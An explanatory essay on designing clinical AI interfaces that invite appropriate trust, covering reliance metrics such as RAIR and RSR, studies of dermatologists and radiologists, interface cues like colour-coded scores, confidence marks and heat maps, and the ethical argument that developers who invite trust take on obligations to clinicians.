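# Designing interfaces that invite appropriate trust in clinical AI tools, and the ethics of doing so

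## What is appropriate trust in a clinical AI tool, and how is it measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision the clinician makes. Older systems applied written rules that a doctor could trace, such as a warning when two drugs on a chart interact. Many newer ones use machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in the records or images of past patients and apply them to the current patient. Clinicians see the model's output through an interface, which may be a number, a colour, a highlighted patch on a scan, or a sentence of advice with a button for accepting it. These features affect how far clinicians follow the advice, so the people who design them influence clinical decisions. This raises the practical question of whether design can help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, and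 the ethical question of what designers owe to the clinicians whose trust they seek. Answering either question requires an account of how much trust is appropriate.

### A colour-coded score

Duke University Health System, which runs three hospitals in North Carolina, has used one such tool since November 2017. Made by Epic, which supplies Duke's electronic health record, it estimates a patient's risk of unplanned readmission, meaning a return to hospital soon after discharge. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every four hours, using the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, orders and earlier use of care. A column in the patient list shows the score in red, yellow or green. Duke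 expected doctors to discuss every patient marked red with a case manager, who could arrange a follow-up visit within seven days, a telephone call within 48 hours, or more intensive help.

The red marking is easy to misread. Staff estimated that they could offer extra help to about a quarter of patients, so Duke set the cut-off to mark the top quarter of scores, which meant a score of about 21. The colour therefore reflects staffing as well as risk. Of the patients marked red, 22 to 25% came back within 30 days, compared with 10 to 12% of all patients. A doctor who assumes that every patient marked red will return will be wrong about three times in four, but the marking is still useful because these patients are about twice as likely to return as the average patient.

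Duke staff had little evidence for deciding how much to trust the readmission score. Epic does not allow Duke to publish the model's exact variables or their weights. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with staff about the score, which found that use had declined and that many staff did not know the tool existed. One resident complained of having no evidence that it made a difference. Readmissions are fairly rare, and the team that discharges a patient often does not see the patient come back.

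### Trust, reliance and what lies between them

Reliance is acting on a tool's output. It is behaviour that an observer can record, such as a case manager booking a call because a patient's score was red. Trust is an attitude that disposes someone to rely. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition most experimenters use, in which the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See (2004) describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For some philosophers, trust also includes an expectation that the tool or its makers *ought* to perform, so that failure warrants blame as well as disappointment.

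Trust, the attitude, often does not match reliance, the behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. A customer can also trust an adviser in general but think a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A resident with eight discharges to finish may accept the red flag simply because checking it would take too long.

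Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a tool and its makers that would make trust in them well placed. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability, either overall or in the case at hand.

A developer, here meaning anyone who designs, sells or deploys the tool, can influence trust without changing trustworthiness at all. An interface cue is any feature of the display, wording or workflow that affects how far a user relies on the tool. Inviting trust means using such cues to encourage responses, including social and emotional ones, that dispose a user to rely. A reassuring tone of voice would be an example. What the clinician may hand over in return is discretionary authority, the standing to settle a question that rules and evidence leave open. If two patients seem equally frail and the ward can make only one follow-up call, a nurse who lets the colour decide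 has given the tool authority of this kind. (Whether the invitation puts the developer under an obligation to the nurse is a matter of dispute.)

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgment. But a clinician may also follow wrong advice reasonably, having no evidence against it.

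*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) argues that over-reliance may be more dangerous at the green end of the scale than at the red end, where most discussion has focused on alarms and recommendations. It proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating a low-risk score, or the absence of an alert, as positive evidence that a patient is safe. The tool makes no recommendation in these cases, so nothing prompts the clinician to weigh one, and if the patient later deteriorates, the incident report will show an ordinary oversight. This is a hypothesis, and the paper offers no measurements of it, but the Duke figures suggest why it matters. If red covers a quarter of patients, as intended, and a little under a quarter of those return, then roughly half of all readmissions come from patients whose score was yellow or green.

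### Why the aim is not maximum trust

Schemmer and colleagues observe that, for a long time, researchers mostly tried to get people to accept as much of a tool's advice as possible. This aim makes sense in some settings. If a tool is right 99% of the time and its user 50%, the user should always follow it. More generally, if a tool's errors are random, so that nobody can tell in advance which advice is bad, the user should always follow the tool if it is more accurate than they are on average and never follow it otherwise, because judging case by case would only add noise.

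The argument for something subtler than blanket acceptance depends on clinicians being able to detect some of the tool's errors, which is likely in medicine. Epic's score draws on data such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, but a nurse may also know that the patient's wife, who managed all his tablets, died last month. Where people hold information that the model lacks, a clinician and a tool together can do better than either alone. A clinician who accepts everything loses this benefit, because they can never be more accurate than the tool. Blanket acceptance also introduces a new kind of harm. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because of incorrect advice. They add that a seller whose interests differ from the user's may be happy with any acceptance, whereas a user wants to accept only good advice.

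The usual aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that this definition leaves much unsettled. It grades reliance by outcome, so a doctor who follows a very accurate tool on a case where no one could have spotted the error counts as over-relying, even though following it was sensible. One could instead grade the strategy, by whether the person or the tool was more likely to be right on that case. Outcome grading is far easier, and nearly all the experimental evidence is based on it, so some of the "over-reliance" measured in these experiments is bad luck.

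### Two rates and a hundred patients

Simply counting how often people end up on the right side of the advice has a flaw. If a doctor and a tool both think a lesion is benign, and it is, the doctor has "followed correct advice" without the advice having done anything. To isolate its effect, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They discard the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from what remains:

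- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of cases in which the person was wrong, the tool was right and the person switched, divided by all cases in which the person was wrong and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of cases in which the person was right, the tool was wrong and the person held firm, divided by all cases in which the person was right and the tool was wrong.

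Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. A low RAIR is under-reliance, and a low RSR is over-reliance.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician judges whether each of 100 patients will be readmitted and then sees the tool's answer.

| Before the advice | Cases | Correct after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and tool both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 20 × RAIR |
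| Only the clinician right | 10 | 10 × RSR |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

The clinician alone gets 70 cases right and the tool alone gets 80. Together they get 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. With an RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.3, the total is 60 + 14 + 3 = 77, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the tool alone. If the RSR rises to 0.8, the total is 60 + 14 + 8 = 82, which is better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results like this, where the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. In this example, a clinician with an RAIR of 0.7 needs an RSR above 0.6 to outperform the tool. The pair can get at most 90 cases right, because choosing well between the two answers doesn't help in the ten cases where both are wrong.

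The table assumes that people keep their answer when the tool agrees with it. The real data below show that this assumption is reasonable.

A cue that makes clinicians follow the tool more, whether it is right or wrong, can raise accuracy and still do harm on balance. Suppose clinicians start out reluctant to change their answers, with an RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.9, and get 60 + 6 + 9 = 75 right. A designer then enlarges the coloured badge and adds a confident sentence, which raises the RAIR to 0.7 and lowers the RSR to 0.3. Clinicians now get 77 right, and a before-and-after study would show an improvement. But while eight wrong answers have been corrected, six patients have lost a correct judgment they would have had under the old badge. If each spoiled answer does over a third more harm than each corrected answer prevents, the redesign does more harm than good.

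Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by getting people to follow more advice, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. On their assumptions, this works even for someone who can't tell the difference at all. If a tool is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, a person who follows half of its recommendations at random will be right 50% of the time, and one who follows 90% of them at random will be right 66% of the time.

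### Dermatologists who would not budge

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates among 223 practising dermatologists, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Each viewed 24 images of skin lesions. The doctors rated each lesion on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw a simulated AI tool's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers truthfully told them that the tool was about 80% accurate. It was right on 19 of the 24 images, with the five errors placed at random.

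In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong and the tool was right. The dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of them, an RAIR of 10%. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the tool was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487, an RSR of 86%. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but would have reached 79% if they had followed every recommendation. They under-relied on the tool on a large scale, missing 1,245 corrections while abandoning 82 right answers. As for the assumption about agreed answers, the dermatologists and the tool agreed in 3,399 cases, and the final answer changed between right and wrong in nine of them.

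Some features of the design probably lowered the RAIR. Slider positions near the middle counted as wrong, so a doctor who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion was not counted as having switched, despite moving a long way towards the advice. But the cut-off does not explain most of the low RAIR, because Küper and colleagues also measured the movement directly and found that doctors moved on average only about a tenth of the way from their first rating to the tool's. Committing to an answer first may have mattered more. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can anchor on their initial guess, and that in many real settings nobody makes one. At Duke, for example, the colour is already in the patient list when the doctor opens it. The experiment also gave doctors no patient history or reasons for the advice, and their answers did not affect any patient's treatment. The 10% is therefore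 not an estimate of what happens in a clinic, but it does show that experienced doctors can leave unused most of the benefit of a tool more accurate than they are, even when told the truth about the tool.

Laypeople seem to change their answers after advice more readily than doctors do. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and those who received advice without explanations had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the result is a reason for caution in applying findings from online workers to doctors. Most of the literature consists of such findings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used laypeople or crowd workers.

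The same review found no agreement on what to count. Ten of the experiments defined over-reliance more broadly, as any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the person thought beforehand. Ten used RAIR and RSR. Two classified each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the result was beneficial or detrimental.

The choice of approach affects whether doctors appear to trust the tool too much or too little. Under the broader approach, the dermatologists' published counts show over-reliance in 56% of the cases where the tool was wrong and under-reliance in 30% of those where it was right, which suggests that the doctors trusted the tool too much. If we count only cases where doctor and tool initially disagreed, over-reliance falls to 14% and under-reliance rises to 90%. The first pair of figures is misleading here because most of the apparent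 over-reliance comes from lesions the doctors had already misjudged before seeing any advice. But a hospital that logs only the advice and the final decision cannot calculate the second pair.

### What questionnaires and acceptance rates leave out

Higher trust scores don't show whether a new interface has made clinicians' reliance on a tool more appropriate. Küper and colleagues measured doctors' trust with a five-item scale that included the statement "I believe in the system." Doctors who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning that they accepted more good advice and more bad advice, much like the clinicians with the enlarged badge. Reported trust also accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how far doctors moved towards the tool's rating.

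Acceptance rates have the same problem, although they look more objective because they record behaviour. Suppose two clinicians see the same hundred patients as before. Dr A has an RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.8, and Dr B has an RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.2. Each agrees with the tool in 86 cases and changes an answer in 16, so their acceptance and switching rates are identical. But Dr A gets 82 patients right, while Dr B gets 70, the same number as without the tool.

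There is also no correct acceptance rate to aim for. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a study of decision support in manufacturing, lists several definitions of excessive reliance in current use. One is that people accept advice more often than the tool is right. By that standard both doctors over-rely, because they accept 86% of the advice and the tool is right 80% of the time, even though Dr A outperforms the tool. Another is that people accept wrong advice after a right first answer more often than they accept right advice after a wrong one. By that standard Dr B over-relies (80% against 40%) and Dr A does not (20% against 70%). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the underlying distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they tell good advice from bad.

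*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues more radically that better metrics will not be enough. Researchers usually measure trust calibration by varying how good the tool is and counting how often people follow isolated recommendations. Benk and Sokol object that this method requires a known right answer for each recommendation and a stable benchmark, although a tool may change its user's beliefs or goals along the way. It also assumes that the options and objectives are already settled, when working them out is often the hard part. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but criticize researchers for applying it to medical diagnosis and much else without checking whether the assumptions still hold.

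Benk and Sokol argue that a more careful formal treatment, like that of Guo and colleagues, would solve the problem only once someone has settled what the outcomes are worth, which is part of what is in doubt. They seem to be right, but how much this matters depends on the task. A biopsy can usually establish whether a lesion is malignant, so RAIR and RSR work for that task. They are poorly suited to tools that draft free text, such as a discharge plan, because two different drafts may both be acceptable. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about generative AI in general.

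The readmission score falls somewhere in between. Records show whether a patient returned within 30 days, but if a red score prompts a phone call that keeps the patient at home, the score will be counted as a false alarm. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that ranking patients by risk does not identify those who would benefit from a particular intervention. Sperber and colleagues report that efforts to shorten hospital stays can work against efforts to prevent readmissions. A doctor who sends a patient with a red score home a day early may have relied too little on the score, or may have taken it fully into account and decided that someone else needed the bed.

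## Which interface cues are used to invite trust, and how is each meant to work?

The main cue in Duke's readmission tool is a colour in the patient list. Other tools show far more cues. For example, a radiologist opening a chest X-ray might see the maker's logo, a note that a regulator has cleared the product, a heat map over the left lung, the words "nodule, 94% confidence" and a button for agreeing. Each can make the radiologist more willing to act on the finding, but only some help the radiologist judge whether it is correct.

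### Evidence and shortcuts

Users can't inspect a tool's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from the interface and the documentation. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call any information that informs this judgment a trustworthiness cue. They adapt their account from research on persuasion and on how people judge websites. In one survey of about 2,500 people, respondents judging a website mentioned its "design look" more often than any other feature.

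People respond to cues either by weighing evidence, which Liao and Sundar call systematic processing, or by using a mental shortcut, or heuristic. A radiologist weighs evidence by checking whether the patch under a heat map has the shape and density of a nodule. A radiologist who only notices the heat map, and assumes that a tool that explains its output must be capable, is using a shortcut. Other common shortcuts are trusting machines in general, or trusting something because an authority has certified it, many people use it, or it comes with numbers. People use shortcuts when they lack the ability or motivation to weigh the evidence, and even a radiologist with the ability may not have time by the thirtieth film of the day.

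A doctor who trusts a tool because a competent outside body has audited it is taking a shortcut, but one that saves time and probably leads to the right view. Because shortcuts can be sound and nobody can weigh everything, Liao and Sundar want designers to make common ones more reliable. For example, people tend to anchor on their first encounter with a tool, so Liao and Sundar suggest showing performance figures during the first training session.

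A cue is "warranted", in their terms, if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something that bears on the tool's trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches the tool's real quality. A sleek design fails the second condition. Every screen has some visual style, so designers can't remove this cue altogether, but they can tone it down while new users are forming their first impressions.

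Whether a cue meets the third condition depends on the user. Liao and Sundar imagine a symptom-checking app used by Eric, a patient, and Jessie, his primary care doctor. The app lists the symptoms that contributed most to its suggested diagnosis. They expect the list to help Jessie, who can reason about the symptoms, and to mislead Eric, who may take the mere existence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Liao and Sundar base these ratings on argument and advise developers to check them by observing real users. They also assume that Jessie is motivated to look closely, which might not be true in a busy clinic.

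### Cues that vary with whether the tool is right

A cue can be truthful and relevant but still not help with the patient at hand. Suppose a tool is right for 80 of every 100 patients, and its screen shows a "high confidence" mark on 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. The screen also shows a polished logo with every output, right or wrong.

| What the clinician sees | Tool right | Tool wrong | Chance that the tool is right |
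|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence mark | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| No mark | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Logo | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The mark splits the patients into a large group for whom the tool is nearly always right and a small group for whom it is usually wrong. A clinician who follows the tool for the 78 marked patients and uses her own judgment for the other 22 will outperform the tool if she gets more than eight of those 22 right. The logo, however well drawn, leaves the tool's chance of being right at 80%. If it persuades her to follow the tool more often, it will do so for good and bad advice alike, like the enlarged badge in the earlier example.

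The mark is informative because it appears three times as often on right outputs as on wrong ones. The odds that the tool is right start at 4 to 1, and seeing the mark raises them to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. If the mark appeared on 90% of both right and wrong outputs, it would look just as reassuring but be no more informative than the logo.

A cue that never changes can still help a hospital choose between tools, as a certificate does if only good tools receive it, though it can't help a doctor choose between two outputs of the same tool. Clinicians can also apply a fixed warning to a particular case by combining it with what they know about the patient. For example, "not tested on children" matters much more when the patient is nine.

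### Faces, pets and manners

The advice that most openly aims to persuade concerns social cues. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics*, Siau and Wang (2018) advise practitioners that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people form initial trust, because people connect emotionally with things that look human and associate dogs with loyalty. To maintain trust, they recommend sociability and "bonding", and give the example of a robot dog that recognises its owner and shows affection. They also recommend measures such as reliability, privacy protection, good reviews from other users and a chance to try the product first. On a hospital ward, the social advice might produce a sepsis assistant that has a first name and a friendly face and greets the nurse at the start of each shift.

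Siau and Wang were writing for business readers about AI and robots in general. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed the research literature with a different aim, to encourage appropriate trust. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, reports that their review covered 127 studies and grouped its design recommendations under appearance, ease of use, communication, transparency and the user's level of control. Social cues fall under appearance and communication. Sheridan also points to research on computer "etiquette", which treats politeness as a way to raise trust.

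In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) tested a single social cue, a photograph of a smiling young doctor. Volunteers answered 30 questions about managing diabetes using a simulated smartphone app, which gave wrong advice on ten of them. Some saw the advice beside the photograph, and others saw the same advice beside a picture of gears. Those who saw the doctor were more likely to accept the advice without looking at the alternatives, even though the same photograph appeared with right and wrong advice. Their accuracy was not significantly higher. Pak and colleagues suggest using such cues where people underuse a fairly reliable aid.

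The volunteers were students and older adults without diabetes, so the result may not carry over to professionals. The nearest evidence on professionals is a study of care robots, cited in the review *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, in which a human-like appearance had no influence on health workers' trust. The proposal to put a friendly face or pet-like persona on a decision support screen remains untested with doctors and nurses.

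### Signs of authority and labels describing the model

Clinicians ask for signs of authority. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author works at the medical technology company Philips, collects examples from earlier studies. In one study, pathologists wanted evidence of approval by the US regulator (the FDA), publication in peer-reviewed journals, and endorsement by respected medical leaders. In a survey about BoneXpert, which estimates bone age from X-rays, 71% of radiologists named performance data and peer-reviewed publications as the most important sources of their trust. A screen based on these preferences might show "FDA cleared" above the scan, with a link to the trial and the name of the department head who supports the tool.

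A certification badge is meant to let clinicians decide whether to trust a tool before the working day begins. Browne and colleagues cite clinicians who didn't expect to make that decision afresh at every recommendation, because they wouldn't have time. The badge is a shortcut, and how well it works depends on the checks behind it. Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from evolutionary theory, that a signal is more reliable if it takes more resources to produce. Independent audits and certification take time and money, so they are harder to fake than a printed accuracy figure, though Liao and Sundar acknowledge that this favours large companies. But in their own example the certificate comes from the developer's internal review board, and they rate it as well founded, which seems generous. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) wanted stronger evidence than this,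 with validation by several groups of investigators, particularly in settings similar to their own.

Labels describing the model are meant to let clinicians judge it for themselves instead of relying on someone else's verdict. The label is usually a model card, a short document stating what a model is for, what data its developers trained it on, how well it performs and where it fails. In a chest X-ray tool, an "About this model" panel might state that the training films came from adults at three city hospitals and that the model often misses small nodules behind the heart. Browne and colleagues describe a team that presented a kind of model card to clinicians at meetings when introducing a sepsis warning system. They also report that pathologists wanted to know the number and variety of training cases, much as they would want to know where a colleague had trained. The label is meant to give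 clinicians realistic expectations, so that a radiologist who has read the X-ray panel, for example, knows to check behind the heart herself.

The evidence for both kinds of cue is mainly what clinicians say they want. None of these sources tested whether showing a clearance badge or an endorsement on screen changes how well clinicians tell good advice from bad.

### Colours, risk categories and confidence scores

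A colour or risk category simplifies a score so that a clinician can take it in at a glance. At Duke, for example, red is meant to prompt a conversation with a case manager. But the colour also hides differences between scores, since 22 and 80 both appear as the same red.

Colour also depends on what the tool predicts, not on whether the prediction is right. Most of the patients Duke marks red do not come back, and neither do roughly 93% of the others, so as a yes-or-no forecast, red is usually wrong and the other colours are usually right. A designer could use colour to show uncertainty instead. AI experts interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) suggested colour-coded warnings on the model's low-confidence findings. A ward that used both schemes would need to teach its staff when red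 meant high risk and when it meant low confidence.

A confidence score is the most direct attempt at a cue that varies with whether the AI is correct. "Nodule, 94%" is meant to let the radiologist move on quickly, while "nodule, 55%" is meant to make her look again. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), understanding the certainty of predictions was central to clinicians' trust in the tool.

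But a percentage is easy to misread. One AI expert warned Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the right place. They also cite a usability test in which radiologists weren't sure which confidence values were clinically meaningful. A score that is informative in one hospital may be less so in another, because uncertainty estimates can become unreliable when patients differ from those in the training data. If the high-confidence mark from the earlier example appeared on 60% of wrong outputs in a new hospital instead of 30%, the chance that a marked output is right would drop from 92% to 86%. The chance that an unmarked one is right would rise from 36% to 50%, and nothing on the screen would show that either figure had changed.

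Some tools withhold an answer. BoneXpert automatically rejects X-rays unsuitable for evaluation, and 48% of the radiologists in the survey said this was important to their trust. Browne and colleagues also suggest letting a radiologist choose a confidence threshold, such as 80%, so that the tool raises only findings above that level.

### Explanations, heat maps and cited sources

Explanations are meant to let the clinician compare the tool's reasons with her own. A study of doctors and pharmacists in cancer care, which *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* describes, used five types. Imagine a tool that advises a pharmacist to reject a chemotherapy order:

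- A local explanation gives the reasons in this case, such as poor kidney function and a falling platelet count.
- A global explanation shows which factors the model weighs most across all patients.
- A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the advice, such as a platelet count above a certain level.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past patients.
- A confidence-based explanation shows how certain the model is.

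Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations to be short and to focus on physiological trends and the patient's history.

The heat map is a visual form of local explanation that puts warm colours over the parts of the scan that influenced the output. If the tool highlights a patch of lung and the radiologist sees only a normal blood vessel there, she has a reason to reject the finding. Only the location of the colours is informative, because a tool that draws a map for every finding will also draw one for its mistakes. A radiologist who is reassured simply because there is a map is therefore relying on something that doesn't indicate whether the finding is correct. The location can also mislead. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite evaluations in which heat maps looked plausible but did not reliably show the basis of the prediction, and performed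 poorly on tests of localisation and repeatability.

Cited sources are meant to let the doctor check a claim. For example, a text-based assistant might recommend an antibiotic and link to a national guideline and two trials. Liao and Sundar mention links only in passing, drawing on earlier research about websites, but their remarks suggest how citations could fail. Seeing many links can lead readers to take a mental shortcut and assume that the content is thorough without opening any of them. A doctor who does this won't know whether the sources support the recommendation or contradict it.

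### Checkpoints in the workflow

A checkpoint changes when the advice appears or what the clinician must do before accepting it. For example, a radiologist might look at a chest X-ray and form an impression before pressing a key to reveal the tool's findings. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recommend this order. They also propose the labels "uncertain" and "verification required" for borderline findings, and a neutral prompt to re-examine an area when the radiologist and the tool disagree. All three are meant to encourage clinicians to weigh the advice carefully and to reduce automation bias.

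Radiologists in the study described already reading the film before looking at the tool's output. They reached a preliminary diagnosis, looked at the output, and then went back to the film to compare, which one likened to a game of spot the difference. A checkpoint would make this habit the default for colleagues who don't have it, but it would also add work. One AI expert pointed out that one extra click becomes a hundred for a doctor who does the task a hundred times. The study did not test any of these checkpoints or labels on clinicians.

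### What radiologists and AI experts want from chest X-ray tools

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists had 5 to 33 years' experience, had each used chest X-ray AI tools for four years, and read about 31 films a day. The interviewers showed no common screen or scenario, so each person talked about tools they already knew.

Both groups regarded heat maps and confidence levels as the foundation of a transparent display. Neither thought radiologists needed to understand the model's inner workings, as long as they could see why it had flagged something. Both wanted uncluttered screens and a way to report errors. Most participants also thought doctors were more likely to trust these tools too little than too much, which fits the finding that some dermatologists rarely changed their answers.

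They differed mainly in emphasis:

| | Radiologists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Urgent findings first, such as a collapsed lung; ambiguous findings hidden or clearly flagged | Training data, the model's origins and its blind spots; written explanations like short radiology reports |
| Display | Heat maps they can switch on and off, with a label for each abnormality | Different displays for different diseases; images that users can manipulate |
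| Feedback | A quick way to mark recurring errors, such as a nipple shadow read as a lesion | Detailed comments on the type and cause of an error |

The radiologists' concern about ambiguous findings came from experience. Diagnosing tuberculosis usually requires the patient's history, which the tool may not have, and a confident label based on the image alone can mislead. They did not reject background information about the model, since several wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the conditions it handles badly. But they disliked long passages of text, which makes the proposed written reports a hard sell. (One AI expert preferred images to text too.)

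These interviews are better evidence of what experienced users will tolerate than of what would improve their decisions. All the radiologists used such a tool daily, so the group didn't include doctors who had tried one and given up. Nine of the ten AI experts worked at universities, and commercial developers' views may differ. One radiologist said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy", but a bad explanation might do that too. Broader research on clinicians also leans towards opinion. Of 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 28 reported gains in trust, confidence or willingness to use a tool, and only 11 documented favourable changes in what clinicians did.

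To reconcile the two sets of wishes, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest showing the location of a finding and its confidence level on the main screen, and keeping details of training data and validation one click away. For an urgent finding such as a collapsed lung, the location, urgency and uncertainty would all be visible at once. They drew a mock-up screen based on the interviews but have not tested it with clinicians.

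## Why would inviting a clinician's trust put the developer under an obligation?

Designers use most of these cues to make clinicians more willing to rely on a tool. In 2022 the philosopher Philip Nickel argued that by inviting trust in this way, developers take on an obligation to clinicians to make that trust well placed. He had in mind advice such as Siau and Wang's, that people will trust an AI sooner if it looks like a loyal pet. Nickel thinks doctors can have good reason to trust a tool, so he doesn't object to inviting trust as such.

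### From a tool's function to a developer's obligation

The argument starts with what a tool is for. A kettle ought to boil water, and one that doesn't is defective. This expectation is normative: it concerns what the kettle should do, which can differ from what anyone predicts it will do. A doctor may predict that the ward's old printer will jam and still hold that it ought to print. If a hospital installs software to support discharge decisions, its doctors can reasonably expect it to predict fairly well which patients will return.

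A doctor who predicts that software will work has grounds for letting it answer a question. Nickel describes a clinician who used to decide whether a fragile patient should get an extra intervention by combining a few readily available data with her own observations. She now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score, so some of her discretionary authority has passed to the tool. For Nickel, trusting a tool means being disposed to give it this authority because one expects both that it will perform and that it ought to.

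The people who built and installed the tool designed it to answer the clinician's question, gave it to her and encouraged her to use it. Nickel concludes that, other things being equal, they must ensure that it answers well, without undermining values such as fairness, well-being, efficiency and transparency. They owe this to the clinician because they have taken over her authority. The obligation is therefore more specific than the general duty to make new medical technology safe.

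A developer can meet this obligation even if some outputs are wrong. Most of the patients Duke marks red do not return, but that is not a breach, because the score is meant to identify patients at higher risk. The developer would breach the obligation by leaving the score on the screen after learning that it no longer identified those patients.

Nickel holds that knowingly putting into practical use a tool that answers clinicians' questions already carries moral weight, so the developer would have an obligation even if the interface had no friendly cues. The cues matter because they change what clinicians expect. A screen that shows "readmission risk: 31" invites a nurse to delegate one narrow question, whereas an assistant with a first name that tells her the patient in bed 4 is ready to go home invites her to delegate a much larger one. The assistant's developer therefore has more to live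 up to.

An obligation based on trust is harder to extend to a clinician who relies on a tool without trusting it. Nickel says that someone who gives a tool authority only because she has no other good option does not trust it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that some clinicians anticipate this. They distinguish trust from "trust-like" behaviour, in which clinicians use a tool they distrust because they have come to depend on it. A nurse whose hospital orders her to follow a tool's score needs protection at least as much as a nurse who trusts it, yet an obligation based on trust seems to give her less.

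Work on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who exercise judgment over someone else's interests, may fill this gap. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a central claim of that literature is that special duties arise from discretionary control, vulnerability and cultivated reliance. None of these requires a trusting attitude. A hospital that orders its nurses to follow a score has brought about their reliance on it, just as it would have by winning their trust.

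### Vulnerability, commitment and discretion

Nickel takes the link between trust and discretion from the philosopher Annette Baier. To trust someone with something you care about, as Baier described it in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is to accept that they could harm it, while being confident that they won't. The trusted person usually has some discretion in looking after it, and can pass off abuse or incompetence as honest judgment. Clinicians face a version of this danger. If a readmission score becomes less accurate for patients who speak little English, each error will look like an ordinary borderline case.

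Baier also thought trusted people can fail by doing too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well, but nobody entrusted him with the decor. A readmission tool that started recommending discharge dates would overstep in the same way, even if the dates were sensible.

Baier explained trust partly by the other person's goodwill, which is an awkward fit for software. Katherine Hawley, another philosopher on whom Nickel draws, explained it by commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to count on the leftovers, but if there are none one day, nobody has let him down, because nobody had committed to feeding him. Likewise, a doctor who notices that patients with thick paper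 files tend to be readmitted can't complain to the supplier of the files when the pattern fails, but she can complain to a company that sold her hospital a readmission score. Baier later wrote in *The possibility of sustaining trust* (1994) that betraying trust one has encouraged is uncontroversially "a grave moral wrong".

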